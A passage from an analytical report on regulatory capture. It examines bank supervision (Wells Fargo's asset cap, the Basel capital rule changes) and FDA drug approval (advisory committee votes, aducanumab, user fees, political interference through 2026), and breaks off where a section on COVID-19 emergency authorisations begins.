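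In 2012 Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. By April 2013 they had found no support for corruption, including the hope of a job in the industry, as a reason for the leniency. They pointed instead to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. A state official who spares a struggling bank because the town needs its loans may be making a mistake, but the bank need not have influenced the decision.

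Research on the revolving door also gives limited support to the common suspicion that examiners go easy on banks to win jobs there. If they did, more of them should leave for the industry when enforcement is weak. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that moves out of regulatory jobs were instead more common when enforcement was intense. Perhaps strict rules make people who understand them more valuable to banks. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms tended to take less risk after hiring a former regulator. But a firm might hire one because it has already decided to be more careful, so the hire may not be the cause. These average results also don't rule out individual abuses. The day before the 2014 hearing, news broke that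 a former New York Fed examiner working at Goldman had received confidential information from an old colleague.

Research gives more cause for concern about banks lobbying the people who write the rules than about examiners hoping for better-paid jobs. Deniz Igan and Thomas Lambert reviewed the evidence for the International Monetary Fund in *Bank Lobbying* (2019), and concluded that it was consistent with capture that weakens rules and enforcement and lets banks take more risk. In one of the best-known studies, mortgage lenders that lobbied more before 2008 made riskier loans and did worse in the crisis, though reckless lenders may simply have had more reason to lobby.

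### The cap on Wells Fargo's growth

The Wells Fargo case is the main example since 2008 of a supervisor using its full powers against a very large bank. For years the bank set such demanding sales targets that thousands of branch staff opened accounts customers had not asked for. In September 2016 two federal agencies and the Los Angeles city attorney fined the bank $185 million. Wells Fargo later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised.

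The board was slow to act. A newspaper described the sales pressure in 2013, and in early 2014 management began listing sales practices as a notable risk in its reports to directors. According to an investigation that the independent directors commissioned and published in April 2017, managers told the board's risk committee in May 2015 that the bank had dismissed 230 employees over the practices. Directors learned the true figure, about 5,300 over five years, only from the settlement in September 2016. As at Silicon Valley Bank, managers gave the directors poor information, but the directors had enough warning to demand better. Supervisors missed chances too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that examined Wells Fargo's main bank, admitted in 2017 that it had not properly followed up hundreds of whistleblower complaints it knew of in 2010.

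After the scandal broke, the chief executive resigned and the board took back tens of millions of dollars in executive pay. The Fed considered these steps insufficient, and on 2 February 2018 it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had improved its governance and risk controls. The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year. The Fed wrote to the remaining directors that the board's oversight had fallen short of the Fed's expectations.

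A cap on assets works differently from a fine. A fine is a single payment, and a large bank can treat it as a cost of doing business. The cost of a cap rises every year that the bank fails to fix its problems, because the gap widens between its actual size and the size it would have reached. If the bank would have grown at a rate *g* from an initial size *A*, and earns a return *r* on each extra dollar of assets, the profit it loses in year *t* is roughly

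*r* × *A* × [(1 + *g*)^*t* − 1]

With *A* at $1.95 trillion, and assuming 5 percent growth and a 1 percent return, the loss is about $1 billion in the first year and $8 billion in the seventh. These figures overstate the harm to shareholders, who would have had to put more capital into a larger bank, but even the first year's loss is several times the 2016 fine. JPMorgan, which had no cap, grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets at the end of 2017 to $4 trillion at the end of 2024, while Wells Fargo stayed just below $2 trillion.

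The order changed the board's membership within months, but the board's conduct took much longer to change. Managers at first expected the Fed to lift the cap within about a year. In March 2020 Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported that directors had let management submit repair plans that regulators found badly inadequate. The chair, Elizabeth Duke, a former Fed governor, resigned within days, as did another director. By then the board had hired Charles Scharf, an outsider, as chief executive, and he replaced much of the senior management. The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it, when it judged that the bank had met the conditions.

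This is good evidence that a supervisor with binding power can make a bank do work its managers had neglected, since they plainly wanted to grow and could do so only by satisfying the Fed. It is weaker evidence about the bank's board, because other agencies also had orders against Wells Fargo, the Justice Department and the securities regulator settled with it for $3 billion in 2020, and Scharf may have done more than the directors. But the board chose Scharf, and the cap gave it a strong reason to choose someone who would repair the controls.

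### What capital rules do

The dispute over capital concerns the rules themselves, where the research on lobbying gives most reason for concern. A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, roughly the value of its assets minus what it owes. When loans go bad, the owners' stake absorbs the losses first, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses without harming its depositors. Regulators usually require capital in proportion to risk. The required amount is

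*K* = *k* × (*w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …)

where *k* is the required ratio, each *A* is the amount of one type of asset, and each *w* is a weight for its risk. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in business loans with a weight of 100 percent, $100 billion in mortgages with a weight of 50 percent, and $50 billion in government bonds with a weight of zero. Its risk-weighted assets are $150 billion, so a ratio of 10 percent requires $15 billion of capital. If regulators lower the weight on mortgages to 40 percent, the requirement falls to $14 billion, although the ratio is still 10 percent. The bank can lend more against the spare billion or pay it out to shareholders.

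Banks generally prefer less capital because borrowed money is cheaper for them, partly because interest is tax-deductible and creditors expect governments to rescue large banks. The public gains from more capital when it prevents a crisis, and loses if banks respond by lending less or charging more. Economists disagree about how much capital would best serve the public.

### From higher requirements to lower ones

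Standards rose after 2008, partly through Basel III, an international agreement on bank rules. In 2018 Congress, with votes from both parties, loosened the rules for all but the largest banks. It raised the threshold for automatically applying the strictest standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and let the Fed decide which of those standards to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Mid-sized banks had lobbied for the change, including Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015.

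In July 2023, four months after that bank failed, the Fed and two other agencies proposed rules to complete Basel III that would have raised capital requirements for banks with more than $100 billion in assets by an estimated 16 percent in total. Barr led the work as vice chair for supervision, and Bowman, then a governor, voted against it. Bank trade groups bought television advertisements, lobbied Congress and prepared to sue. They argued that the plan would make mortgages and small-business loans more expensive, a concern that some housing and civil-rights groups shared. In September 2024 Barr outlined a softer version that would have raised requirements for the largest banks by about 9 percent. The agencies never adopted it. After the presidential election Barr gave up the vice chairmanship, saying he wanted to avoid a dispute over the post, but remained a governor. Bowman, a former community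 banker and Kansas state bank commissioner, succeeded him as vice chair in 2025.

On 19 March 2026 the agencies proposed to lower requirements instead. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026), Fed staff estimated that the proposals would together reduce required common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, by 4.8 percent for the largest and most international banks, 5.2 percent for other large banks and 7.8 percent for smaller ones. A 4.8 percent cut would lower a $100 billion requirement to $95.2 billion. The Fed's board voted 6–1 to seek public comment on the proposals, and Barr cast the only vote against.

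Bowman accepts that banks needed more capital after the crisis, but thinks regulators set some requirements too high for low-risk activities. In her view, this has limited lending, pushed business towards less regulated firms and added cost without making banks much safer. She told senators in February 2026 that she was building the framework "from the bottom up" rather than working back from a chosen total, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators field lawmaker questions on Basel endgame, stablecoins* (2026). Her main example was mortgage lending, which she believes banks have withdrawn from because of the existing rules.

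Barr called the proposals "unnecessary and unwise". He said regulators could adopt the Basel reforms, and refine the extra requirement for the very largest banks, without materially weakening the rules. This is a strong reply to part of Bowman's case. If the weights on mortgages are too high, regulators can lower them and raise other requirements to compensate, so mistakes in particular weights do not by themselves justify requiring less capital in total. Bowman also needs to show that the present total is too high, and her argument about business moving to less regulated firms is more relevant to that.

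Whether this amounts to capture depends on why the regulators changed course. In under three years, they went from proposing a 16 percent rise in capital requirements to proposing a cut of about 5 percent, which was the direction the industry wanted. The American Bankers Association and four other trade groups called the 2026 proposals "an important step forward". The industry had also campaigned publicly. But Bowman had opposed the 2023 plan from the beginning, and an election put her in charge, so the 2026 proposals might well have looked much the same without the industry's advertisements.

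The campaign's influence is easier to see in September 2024, when Barr, under the same president, roughly halved the capital increase he had proposed for the largest banks. But some of the critics had no stake in bank profits, and Barr may have thought they were right. Neither change meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, mainly because nobody has established how much capital the public interest required.

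Politicians pushed in the same direction as the banks. At a hearing in June 2026, a Republican subcommittee chairman said he was glad that regulators had "listened to bipartisan calls" from Congress on the new Basel proposal, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Full Committee Highlights Policy Alignment with Prudential Regulators*. It is not political interference for legislators to press for general rules they prefer, as long as they leave decisions about particular banks to supervisors. Bowman told the Senate in February that regulators must be apolitical.

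### Changes to supervision in 2026

Bowman has also changed how the Fed examines banks. In a speech summarised in Mondaq's *Vice Chair Bowman Talks Tailoring*, she said supervisors should concentrate on material financial risks and match their scrutiny to a bank's size and complexity. This focus addresses one problem in the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners had paid far more formal attention to computer systems than to interest-rate risk. It would have helped less at Wells Fargo, where the fake accounts were mainly a failure of conduct and never threatened the bank's solvency.

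The Fed has also been releasing more banks from enforcement actions, the kind of order that restricted Wells Fargo for seven years. Democratic senators criticised the increase in February 2026, according to the Brazilian news report *Vice-presidente do Fed diz que pretende aprovar novas regras bancárias* (2026). Bowman replied that regulators work with each bank to decide whether it has dealt with its risks, and promised to review whether they had released too many. The number of releases does not show whether there were too many, because a bank that has fixed its problems ought to be released. Outsiders would need to know what each bank had fixed, and much of that information is confidential.

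The annual stress tests, in which the Fed estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession, are also changing. Bowman wants the Fed to disclose more about its models and scenarios so that banks can plan, though banks that know the test in advance can also arrange their assets to pass it. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reported that she was still announcing additions to the new framework on 18 September 2026.

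The Fed's plans for a wider reorganisation became public on 6 October 2026. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reports that the Fed will divide supervision into five regions and put one regional leader in charge. A single leader could reduce confusion over who may make decisions, which Starling blamed for part of the delay at Silicon Valley Bank. The Fed also plans to raise the asset thresholds at which tougher standards begin. In November 2025, Republicans on the House committee had asked regulators to index the thresholds to inflation. There is a reasonable case for this, since inflation pushes banks that are smaller in real terms over a threshold fixed in dollars. But higher thresholds could delay closer supervision of a fast-growing bank, as the 2018 increase did at Silicon Valley Bank.

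## Drug approval in the United States: advisers' votes, industry fees and aducanumab

Drug approval leaves a fuller record than bank supervision, where examiners work mostly in private and outsiders can rarely compare the advice a supervisor received with what the supervisor did. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, consults outside experts who vote in public, and anyone can check later whether the drug went on sale. Researchers have counted how often the FDA's decisions match the votes. For aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, congressional investigators also obtained internal documents from the company and the FDA.

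### How the FDA decides

A company that wants to sell a new drug submits its trial results to the FDA, where staff physicians, statisticians and other scientists review them. The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which has traditionally meant two well-run trials with favourable results. Staff also judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. A senior official then decides whether to approve the drug and may overrule staff who disagree.

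Before deciding whether to approve a drug, the FDA can ask an advisory committee for its opinion. According to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a committee usually has permanent members, who serve for several years, and temporary voting members, who join a particular meeting because of their expertise. Most are physicians or scientists from outside the agency, though some represent patients, consumers or industry. They read briefing documents from the FDA and the company and question both in an open meeting. According to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), they usually vote on whether the FDA should approve the drug or whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

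The advisory committee's vote does not bind the FDA. FDA officials also word the question the committee votes on, choose its temporary members and write much of what it reads. Under a 2007 law, they can decide on a new drug without consulting a committee if they explain why in writing.

The public part of a meeting tends to favour the company. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* summarises a study of 1,481 testimonies at 155 meetings between 2015 and 2023. Nearly half of the speakers were patients or their relatives, and most speakers wanted the drug approved. A patient who hopes for a treatment has a strong reason to attend, while people who might later be harmed by the drug, or pay a little more for insurance because of it, don't yet know that it will affect them. Stigler had noticed a similar imbalance between producers and voters.

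### Advisers' votes and FDA decisions

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings that the FDA's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. At 219 of them, members voted on whether the FDA should approve a new drug. They favoured approval 149 times, opposed it 66 times and tied four times. The researchers checked what the FDA had done by one year after each vote, and again in November 2022.

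| | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approved the drug after a favourable vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| FDA withheld approval after an unfavourable vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.

In the first year, FDA officials followed unfavourable votes about as often as favourable ones. Over a longer period, they approved a third of the drugs that advisers had opposed. Among drugs that reached the market, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. New evidence often arrived during that time, so a late approval does not necessarily mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. But officials seldom asked the committee to review that evidence, and only eight drugs had a second vote. The committee had opposed six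 of them the first time but supported all eight the second time, and the FDA then approved them all.

Advisers voted that the FDA should wait for further trial results before approving the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results came in. In other cases, the FDA was stricter than its advisers. It never approved five of the drugs they had supported, and it asked for the withdrawal of two uses of the cancer drug atezolizumab that they had voted to keep. An earlier study, cited by Daval and colleagues, found that when the FDA and its advisers disagreed between 2008 and 2015, the FDA was more often the stricter of the two. This strictness is evidence that the FDA does not simply serve the industry.

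By November 2022, the FDA's decisions on new drugs had matched its advisory committees' votes in 88 percent of cases. Committees favoured 71 percent of these drugs and the FDA eventually approved 78 percent, so if votes and decisions were unrelated, they would still match in (0.71 × 0.78) + (0.29 × 0.22), or about 62 percent of cases. The actual figure is far higher, so the two are clearly related.

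They might go together only because advisers and officials read the same trial data. Suppose that the data point to one right answer, and that advisers and officials each find it, independently, with probability *p*. They will then agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

When *p* is 0.94, this comes to 0.89, about the rate Daval and colleagues found, even though nobody in the example influences anybody else. The researchers also mention the possibility that the FDA arranges the meeting to favour the decision it wants. Ruling out these explanations would require evidence of what officials intended before the vote.

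FDA officials can also keep their agreement with advisers high by choosing when to consult them. An earlier study by Daval and others, described in Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*, found that the FDA had consulted a committee on 55 percent of the new drugs it approved in 2010 and 59 percent in 2011, but only 8 percent in 2020 and 6 percent in 2021. Daval said the decline raised concerns about how the FDA chose to use independent advice (Craven 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*). The research review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* concludes from the later figures that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals. The counts alone cannot establish that motive. The FDA may also have consulted committees less often because meetings take a lot of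 time and money and because the pandemic disrupted its work.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is one of the few cases in which officials' preference before the vote is on record. The drug is an antibody that removes amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, began two large trials in 2015 and stopped both on 21 March 2019, because an independent committee monitoring the data had concluded that they were unlikely to show a benefit.

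That forecast used data collected up to December 2018. When Biogen added the later data, the two trials had different results. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined about 22 percent more slowly than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In Study 301, patients on the high dose did no better than those on the placebo. Biogen argued that more patients in Study 302 had received the full high dose for long enough, and that patients in Study 301 who had done so also seemed to do better. But the company singled out these patients after seeing the results, and anyone who searches through enough subgroups will usually find one that did well by chance.

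Expecting two successful trials protects against this kind of luck. If a drug does nothing and each trial has a 2.5 percent chance of a falsely favourable result, at least one of two trials will look favourable about 5 percent of the time (1 − 0.975²), but both will look favourable only about 0.06 percent of the time (0.025²).

In May 2019 Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, told Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, about the new findings at a conference. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, which took place in June, and there the FDA proposed that its staff and the company analyse the data together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), based on an 18-month investigation by staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, reports at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the following year. The FDA could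 not give the full number because its records were incomplete. An FDA reviewer said that Biogen had kept the records of the joint meetings.

FDA staff disagreed about the aducanumab data. In September 2019 one of the agency's statisticians concluded that the data did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. The statisticians took part in the joint work for a time, but were no longer invited after they raised concerns about the analyses.

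Dunn's office and Biogen wrote a single briefing document for the advisory committee's meeting, although the agency and the company normally write separate ones. The FDA had used joint documents only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. The statisticians saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due. In October 2020 FDA staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into the company's part of the document. An internal FDA review later found that the document had favoured approval, and that a joint document was inappropriate when the agency's reviewers disagreed so much.

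On 6 November 2020, ten of the 11 voting members of the FDA's advisory committee said that it was not reasonable to treat Study 302 as the main evidence that aducanumab worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA had chosen the members and written much of what they read, yet none of them supported the case its neuroscience office had made. By this measure the committee was independent, but it had no power to block the drug's approval.

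For five months after the vote, the FDA continued to consider ordinary approval. On 7 April 2021 an internal council of FDA experts also gave an unfavourable opinion, and officials then turned to accelerated approval. This route is for drugs that treat serious conditions lacking good treatments. It lets the FDA approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm that patients do benefit. For aducanumab, the surrogate was the reduction in amyloid plaque, and Biogen had until August 2029 to finish the confirming trial.

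In November, Dunn had told the advisers that the FDA was not using amyloid as a surrogate. The FDA's 2018 guidance said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that a change in amyloid would predict a benefit. Officials did not put the new question to the advisory committee or the internal council. At a meeting on 26 April, several senior officials supported accelerated approval, but the head of biostatistics objected that the evidence did not justify any kind of approval.

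The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021. The label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people in its early stages. A month later, after criticism from doctors, the FDA narrowed the label at Biogen's request. By then, three members of the advisory committee had resigned in protest. One of them, the Harvard physician Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study of 409 meetings, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history."

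### The case for approving it

More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's disease, and the FDA had approved no new drug for it since 2003. The Alzheimer's Association, the largest American patient group for the disease, urged the FDA to approve aducanumab, as did many families. Another trial would take several years, and by then the disease of patients in the early stages might be too advanced for the drug to help. Accelerated approval is meant to give such patients earlier access to a treatment whose benefit is uncertain. The argument for early access is weaker when a drug has serious side effects, and about 40 percent of trial patients on the high dose of aducanumab had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, though many had no symptoms.

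The FDA said that it had drawn on three drug programmes in its judgement about amyloid, and that some of the data had not been available when the advisers met. Two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, had shown a link between removing plaque and slower decline. In September 2022 a trial in 1,795 people found that lecanemab slowed decline, which supported the FDA's reasoning. But two months later another anti-amyloid antibody, gantenerumab, failed in two trials. Neither result could show whether aducanumab itself worked.

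The FDA also defended its contacts with Biogen, telling Fortune (2022) that frequent interaction with companies was part of its job because it needed adequate information for its decisions. Its internal review had found the contacts appropriate, though more extensive than usual in some respects. This defence is somewhat persuasive for the early discussions, since a scientist trying to understand odd results would naturally ask the people who had collected them, but it does not explain why officials left out their own statisticians.

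### Who stopped aducanumab

Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year and expected annual sales to peak at as much as $18 billion. Sales in 2021 came to $3 million. The federal health service for veterans and several large hospitals and insurers had declined to offer or pay for the drug. In December Biogen announced that it would halve the price.

More than 85 percent of the patients Biogen hoped to treat had Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. On 7 April 2022 Medicare decided to cover aducanumab only for patients in approved studies. Less than a month later, Biogen announced that it was dismantling most of its sales operation for the drug. In January 2024 it abandoned aducanumab and ended the trial meant to confirm a benefit, saying it wanted to put the money into other Alzheimer's treatments.

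Medicare, with help from the hospitals and insurers that had refused earlier, therefore limited the use of aducanumab, which the advisory committee had no power to do. Medicare could do this because it applies a different legal test. The FDA decides whether a drug is effective and safe enough to sell, while Medicare decides whether a treatment is "reasonable and necessary" for the people it insures. Medicare also controlled the money, which gave it binding power over most of the market but also a financial interest in refusing. Based on Biogen's forecasts, the drug could have cost Medicare $12 billion in one year, and Medicare had already raised its 2022 premiums partly to prepare for it.

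Patient groups objected that Medicare was in effect overruling the FDA. Medicare's restriction also applied to other anti-amyloid antibodies with accelerated approval, so most patients could not get Medicare to pay for lecanemab until that drug received ordinary approval in July 2023. The advisers may have influenced the outcome indirectly, because their public vote and resignations gave doctors and insurers a reason to look harder at the evidence, though they could also read the trial results for themselves.

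Aducanumab comes closer to capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense than any of the banking cases. The legal standard of substantial evidence defines the public interest fairly clearly, officials moved away from that standard in Biogen's favour, and the company deliberately pursued what its documents called a "high-touch engagement strategy" with regulators. It is less clear that Biogen's efforts caused the shift. The FDA proposed the joint analysis and was the first to suggest the broad label, which some Biogen staff thought unwise. Dunn had thought from early on that Study 302 might be "a home run". Officials eager for a first real treatment could have made the same mistake even if Biogen had been less persistent.

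### Fees and deadlines

The fees that companies pay the FDA are a more general reason to suspect capture. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, because reviews were taking years and the FDA had too few staff. In return, the FDA agreed to target dates for finishing reviews. For most new drugs, the target is now ten months for a standard review and six for a priority review, after a two-month check of the application. In recent years these and similar fees have supplied nearly half of the agency's budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, on terms that the FDA first negotiates with the industry.

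A company owes the application fee whatever the FDA decides, and Congress sets the total to be raised, so the agency does not gain money by approving one more drug. The fees could still affect decisions, because officials may hesitate to anger an industry they must soon negotiate with, and staff may rush to meet the target dates. Researchers have paid much more attention to whether staff rush, because dates are easier to measure than hesitation.

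In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who devised the three-part test for capture with Moss, published a study of these deadlines with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons were about five times as high for drugs the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. So few drugs were withdrawn, however, that the true ratio might have been only slightly above one. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that they found no significant difference after correcting them. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data but maintained that the pattern held. In 2012 a larger analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

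Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so be more likely to reach a decision close to the deadline. A 2021 study by the economists Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li partly avoids this problem by looking at calendar dates. The FDA approved more drugs at the end of the month, in December and before major holidays, and those drugs had more reports of serious side effects. Companies' fees do not depend on holidays, which suggests that any harm comes from staff hurrying to finish. That would be a fault in how Congress and the FDA designed the system, and poor evidence of capture.

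Slower reviews would also have led to deaths. Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of patients' lives. They estimated that patients had lost at most 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. The estimate depends on how much the drugs approved sooner helped patients, which is hard to measure, and it excludes harm from drugs that stayed on the market. But it would have to be badly wrong for the 1992 fee system to have harmed patients overall.

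### Careers and reputation

FDA reviewers often go on to work for the industry. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the FDA, 15 later worked for or advised drug companies. In 2018 the journal *Science* found that 11 of 16 medical reviewers who had left for new jobs were working for or advising companies they had recently regulated. Neither count shows that these reviewers had been lenient, since drug companies, like banks, may value people who know the rules. A better test would compare the decisions of reviewers who later joined the industry with those of reviewers who stayed, on similar applications.

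Carpenter himself made the best-known argument against treating the FDA as captured by the drug industry. In *Reputation and Power*, his 2010 history of the agency, he argues that the FDA's power comes largely from its reputation for scientific rigour, and that its officials protect this reputation even when that means opposing companies. Much of the reputation dates from the early 1960s, when the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries.

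Concern for reputation can also make officials too cautious. Suppose a drug works with probability *p*, saves *B* lives if it works and costs *H* lives if it doesn't. Approving it saves lives on average when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

If the benefit of approving a drug that works equals the harm of approving one that doesn't, the FDA should approve any drug that is more likely than not to work. But the public will notice deaths from an approved drug, while hardly anyone can identify the patients who died waiting for one. If officials therefore give three times as much weight to the deaths they might cause, they will wait until the probability that the drug works reaches 75 percent.

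The approval of aducanumab does not fit a simple picture of a cautious agency. Carpenter's theory can explain the approval, because it holds that officials care about their standing with several groups, including patients, who wanted the drug. But the theory could also have explained a refusal by pointing to a different group, so it is hard to test on a single case.

### Drug review in 2025 and 2026

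In 2025 the FDA's leaders used the charge that the drug industry had captured the agency as a reason to rely less on outside advisers. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, accused the agency of being a "sock puppet" of the industry, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. In April the new commissioner, Marty Makary, limited the number of drug company employees on advisory committees. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that in September George Tidmarsh, the head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency would like to stop asking experts to vote on individual drugs, because "I don't think they're needed."

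The FDA's advisory committees met 29 times in 2023, 38 times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025. A count by Genevieve Kanter, a professor of public policy, found a 72 percent fall in meetings about drugs, according to the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. The FDA also went against its advisers more often, although with so few meetings a few cases could change the rate substantially. Removing industry employees from committees addresses one possible source of bias, but cancelling meetings doesn't address any, because it leaves decisions to officials who talk to companies in private.

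Makary left in May 2026, about two weeks after Prasad, who had joined the FDA as head of its centre for vaccines and gene therapies. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, brought the committees back. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* reported in July that the committee for cell and gene therapies had only four standing members, so it would depend heavily on temporary ones.

That committee met on 29 and 30 July to consider two treatments the FDA had already rejected. It voted 9–3 against Capricor's cell therapy for the heart damage caused by Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. The next day it voted 10–3 for Replimune's treatment for advanced skin cancer, although FDA reviewers had called the company's main trial "not interpretable", according to BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust*. In August the FDA gave Replimune's drug accelerated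 approval. BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability* adds that the agency seemed willing to help Capricor strengthen its data.

The Replimune vote may not be what changed the FDA's decision. The agency had rejected the drug twice, most recently in April, but the people in charge had changed too. Diamantas had met patient groups to repair relations, and the agency had already agreed to review the drug again when it called the meeting. The new leaders may already have favoured approval, in which case the vote mainly made it easier for them to overrule their reviewers. Officials had no such support when they approved aducanumab.

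Another committee's vote in July showed how much its advice depends on who its members are. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that the committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids, despite a lack of substantial evidence that they were safe or effective. The vote was a victory for Kennedy's health agenda. The week before, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. A researcher who had studied the public hearings told Harvard Gazette in 2025 that the administration had also convened ad hoc panels whose members had apparent "intellectual conflicts of interest" on its favoured subjects. Such conflicts can make a panel's advice predictable even if no member takes money. On 30 September 2026 the FDA announced a nationwide effort to recruit new committee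 members (FDA, 2026).

Political appointees also became more involved in the fastest reviews. In June 2025 Makary began giving vouchers for quicker decisions to drugs that served national priorities. BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* cites a Reuters report that a council of political appointees had overseen these reviews. By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers. Richard Pazdur, a former head of the drug centre who had supported aducanumab's accelerated approval in 2021, left the agency in December 2025. A month later he said that the firewall between political appointees and review decisions had been breached (Sutter, 2026, *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*).

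An official FDA memo confirmed that Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug centre, had intervened in the review of Tzield, a diabetes drug made by Sanofi. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’*, Sanofi reportedly asked the FDA to take back its voucher for a faster review as a result. If Sanofi gave it up to escape an official's attention, the company had plainly not captured the agency. The case looks more like political interference, though less so if Høeg was acting on her own scientific opinion rather than for the administration.

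Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had stopped advancing new voucher applications and that the council was dormant. The FDA replied that the programme was continuing and that career staff were evaluating the drugs that already had vouchers. Outside the programme, the White House still influences what the agency examines. The Los Angeles Times' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026) reported that the FDA is reviewing the safety of the abortion pill mifepristone at President Trump's request. His request would become interference if he also pressed for a particular conclusion.

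On 17 November the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner, the presidential adviser Heidi Overton. Senators of both parties had questioned whether she would be willing to disagree with Trump. Acting leaders still run the FDA, which has lost about a fifth of its workforce. Diamantas chose to revive the advisory committees, and a future commissioner could stop most of their meetings as easily as Makary did.

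## Scientific committees under political pressure in the COVID-19 pandemic

The pressure on the FDA to approve aducanumab came mostly from the drug's maker and patients, but during the COVID-19 pandemic the strongest pressure came from the White House. Between March and December 2020, the FDA ruled on two treatments and a vaccine that President Trump wanted released quickly while he was seeking re-election. The law and the commissioner, Stephen Hahn, were the same throughout, so comparing these decisions is fairer than comparing decisions by different agencies.

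Much of the evidence comes from a 2022 investigation by the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which obtained emails and text messages and interviewed Hahn. Democrats led the panel (PBS, *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment*, 2022) and had an interest in criticising a Republican White House, while Hahn had an interest in showing that he had resisted. The emails and text messages are harder to dispute, and some are unflattering to Hahn.

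### A lower standard for emergencies

In a public health emergency, the FDA can issue an emergency use authorisation, which lets companies supply a medical product it has not approved. According to FDLI's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), the health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify such authorisations. The FDA must then conclude that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. There must also be no adequate, approved and available alternative, according to LexisNexis' *FDA Emergency Use Authorizations*. Once the emergency ends, companies can legally sell the product only if it passes the standard review.

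"May be effective" is a much lower standard than the "substantial evidence" that ordinary approval requires. In an emergency with no other treatment, releasing a drug that will probably fail may still be worthwhile because it could save so many lives if it works. But a low standard also makes it easier for politicians to argue that a weak product meets it.

### Hydroxychloroquine

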